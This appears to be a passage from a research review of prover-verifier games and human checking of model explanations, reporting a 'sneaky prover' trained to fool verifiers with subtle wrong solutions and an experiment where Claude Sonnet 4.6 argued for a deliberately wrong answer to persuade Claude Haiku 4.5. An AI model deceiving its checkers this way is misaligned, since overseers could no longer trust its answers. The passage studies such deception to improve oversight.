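The sneaky prover acts as an adapting policy, so this remedy addresses adaptation directly. Over the rounds, it took longer to find wrong solutions that fooled the verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. People with 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and faster in later rounds. When the researchers instead trained a prover only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder for people to judge. People also judged the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately in later rounds, although Kirchner and colleagues say this pilot study had design flaws.

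The method needs problems with known answers, and it didn't work when the verifier was as large as the prover, possibly because the prover could then predict the verifier's mistakes. It also made the prover less accurate. The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the legibility tax.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, use one model to solve a problem and another to rewrite the solution so that it is easier to check but keeps the same answer. When the original answer is wrong, the rewriting model loses reward for making it convincing. The pair got 56.9% of problems right, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for a model trained with the ordinary prover-verifier game. The gap between the pair and the ordinary game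 may exaggerate the benefit of using two models, because the model in the ordinary game had no room to reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee suggest may have hurt it. They didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

Zhu and colleagues report that ordinary training doesn't make errors easier to spot. They studied cases where judges had accepted a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem before seeing an explanation. Judges caught 72% of these errors with explanations from one version of an 8-billion-parameter model, but only 60% with explanations from a version trained further on people's preferences.

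Rewriting explanations in a clearer or simpler style made school mathematics answers harder to judge for all three models tested. Adding new information worked better. In mathematics, Zhu and colleagues compared each answer with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out disagreements in the explanation, which raised judges' balanced accuracy by 2 to 8 percentage points. On factual questions, having a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones produced a similar gain. Both methods take extra computation, so a developer would have to weigh them against running more deep checks.

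A weak checker can also resist a stronger model without special training. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended a deliberately wrong answer to a difficult science question in up to 12 rounds of discussion with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 6.1% of 198 runs, and in 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model. Sonnet had not trained against Haiku, though, and a policy trained on thousands of verdicts might succeed much more often.
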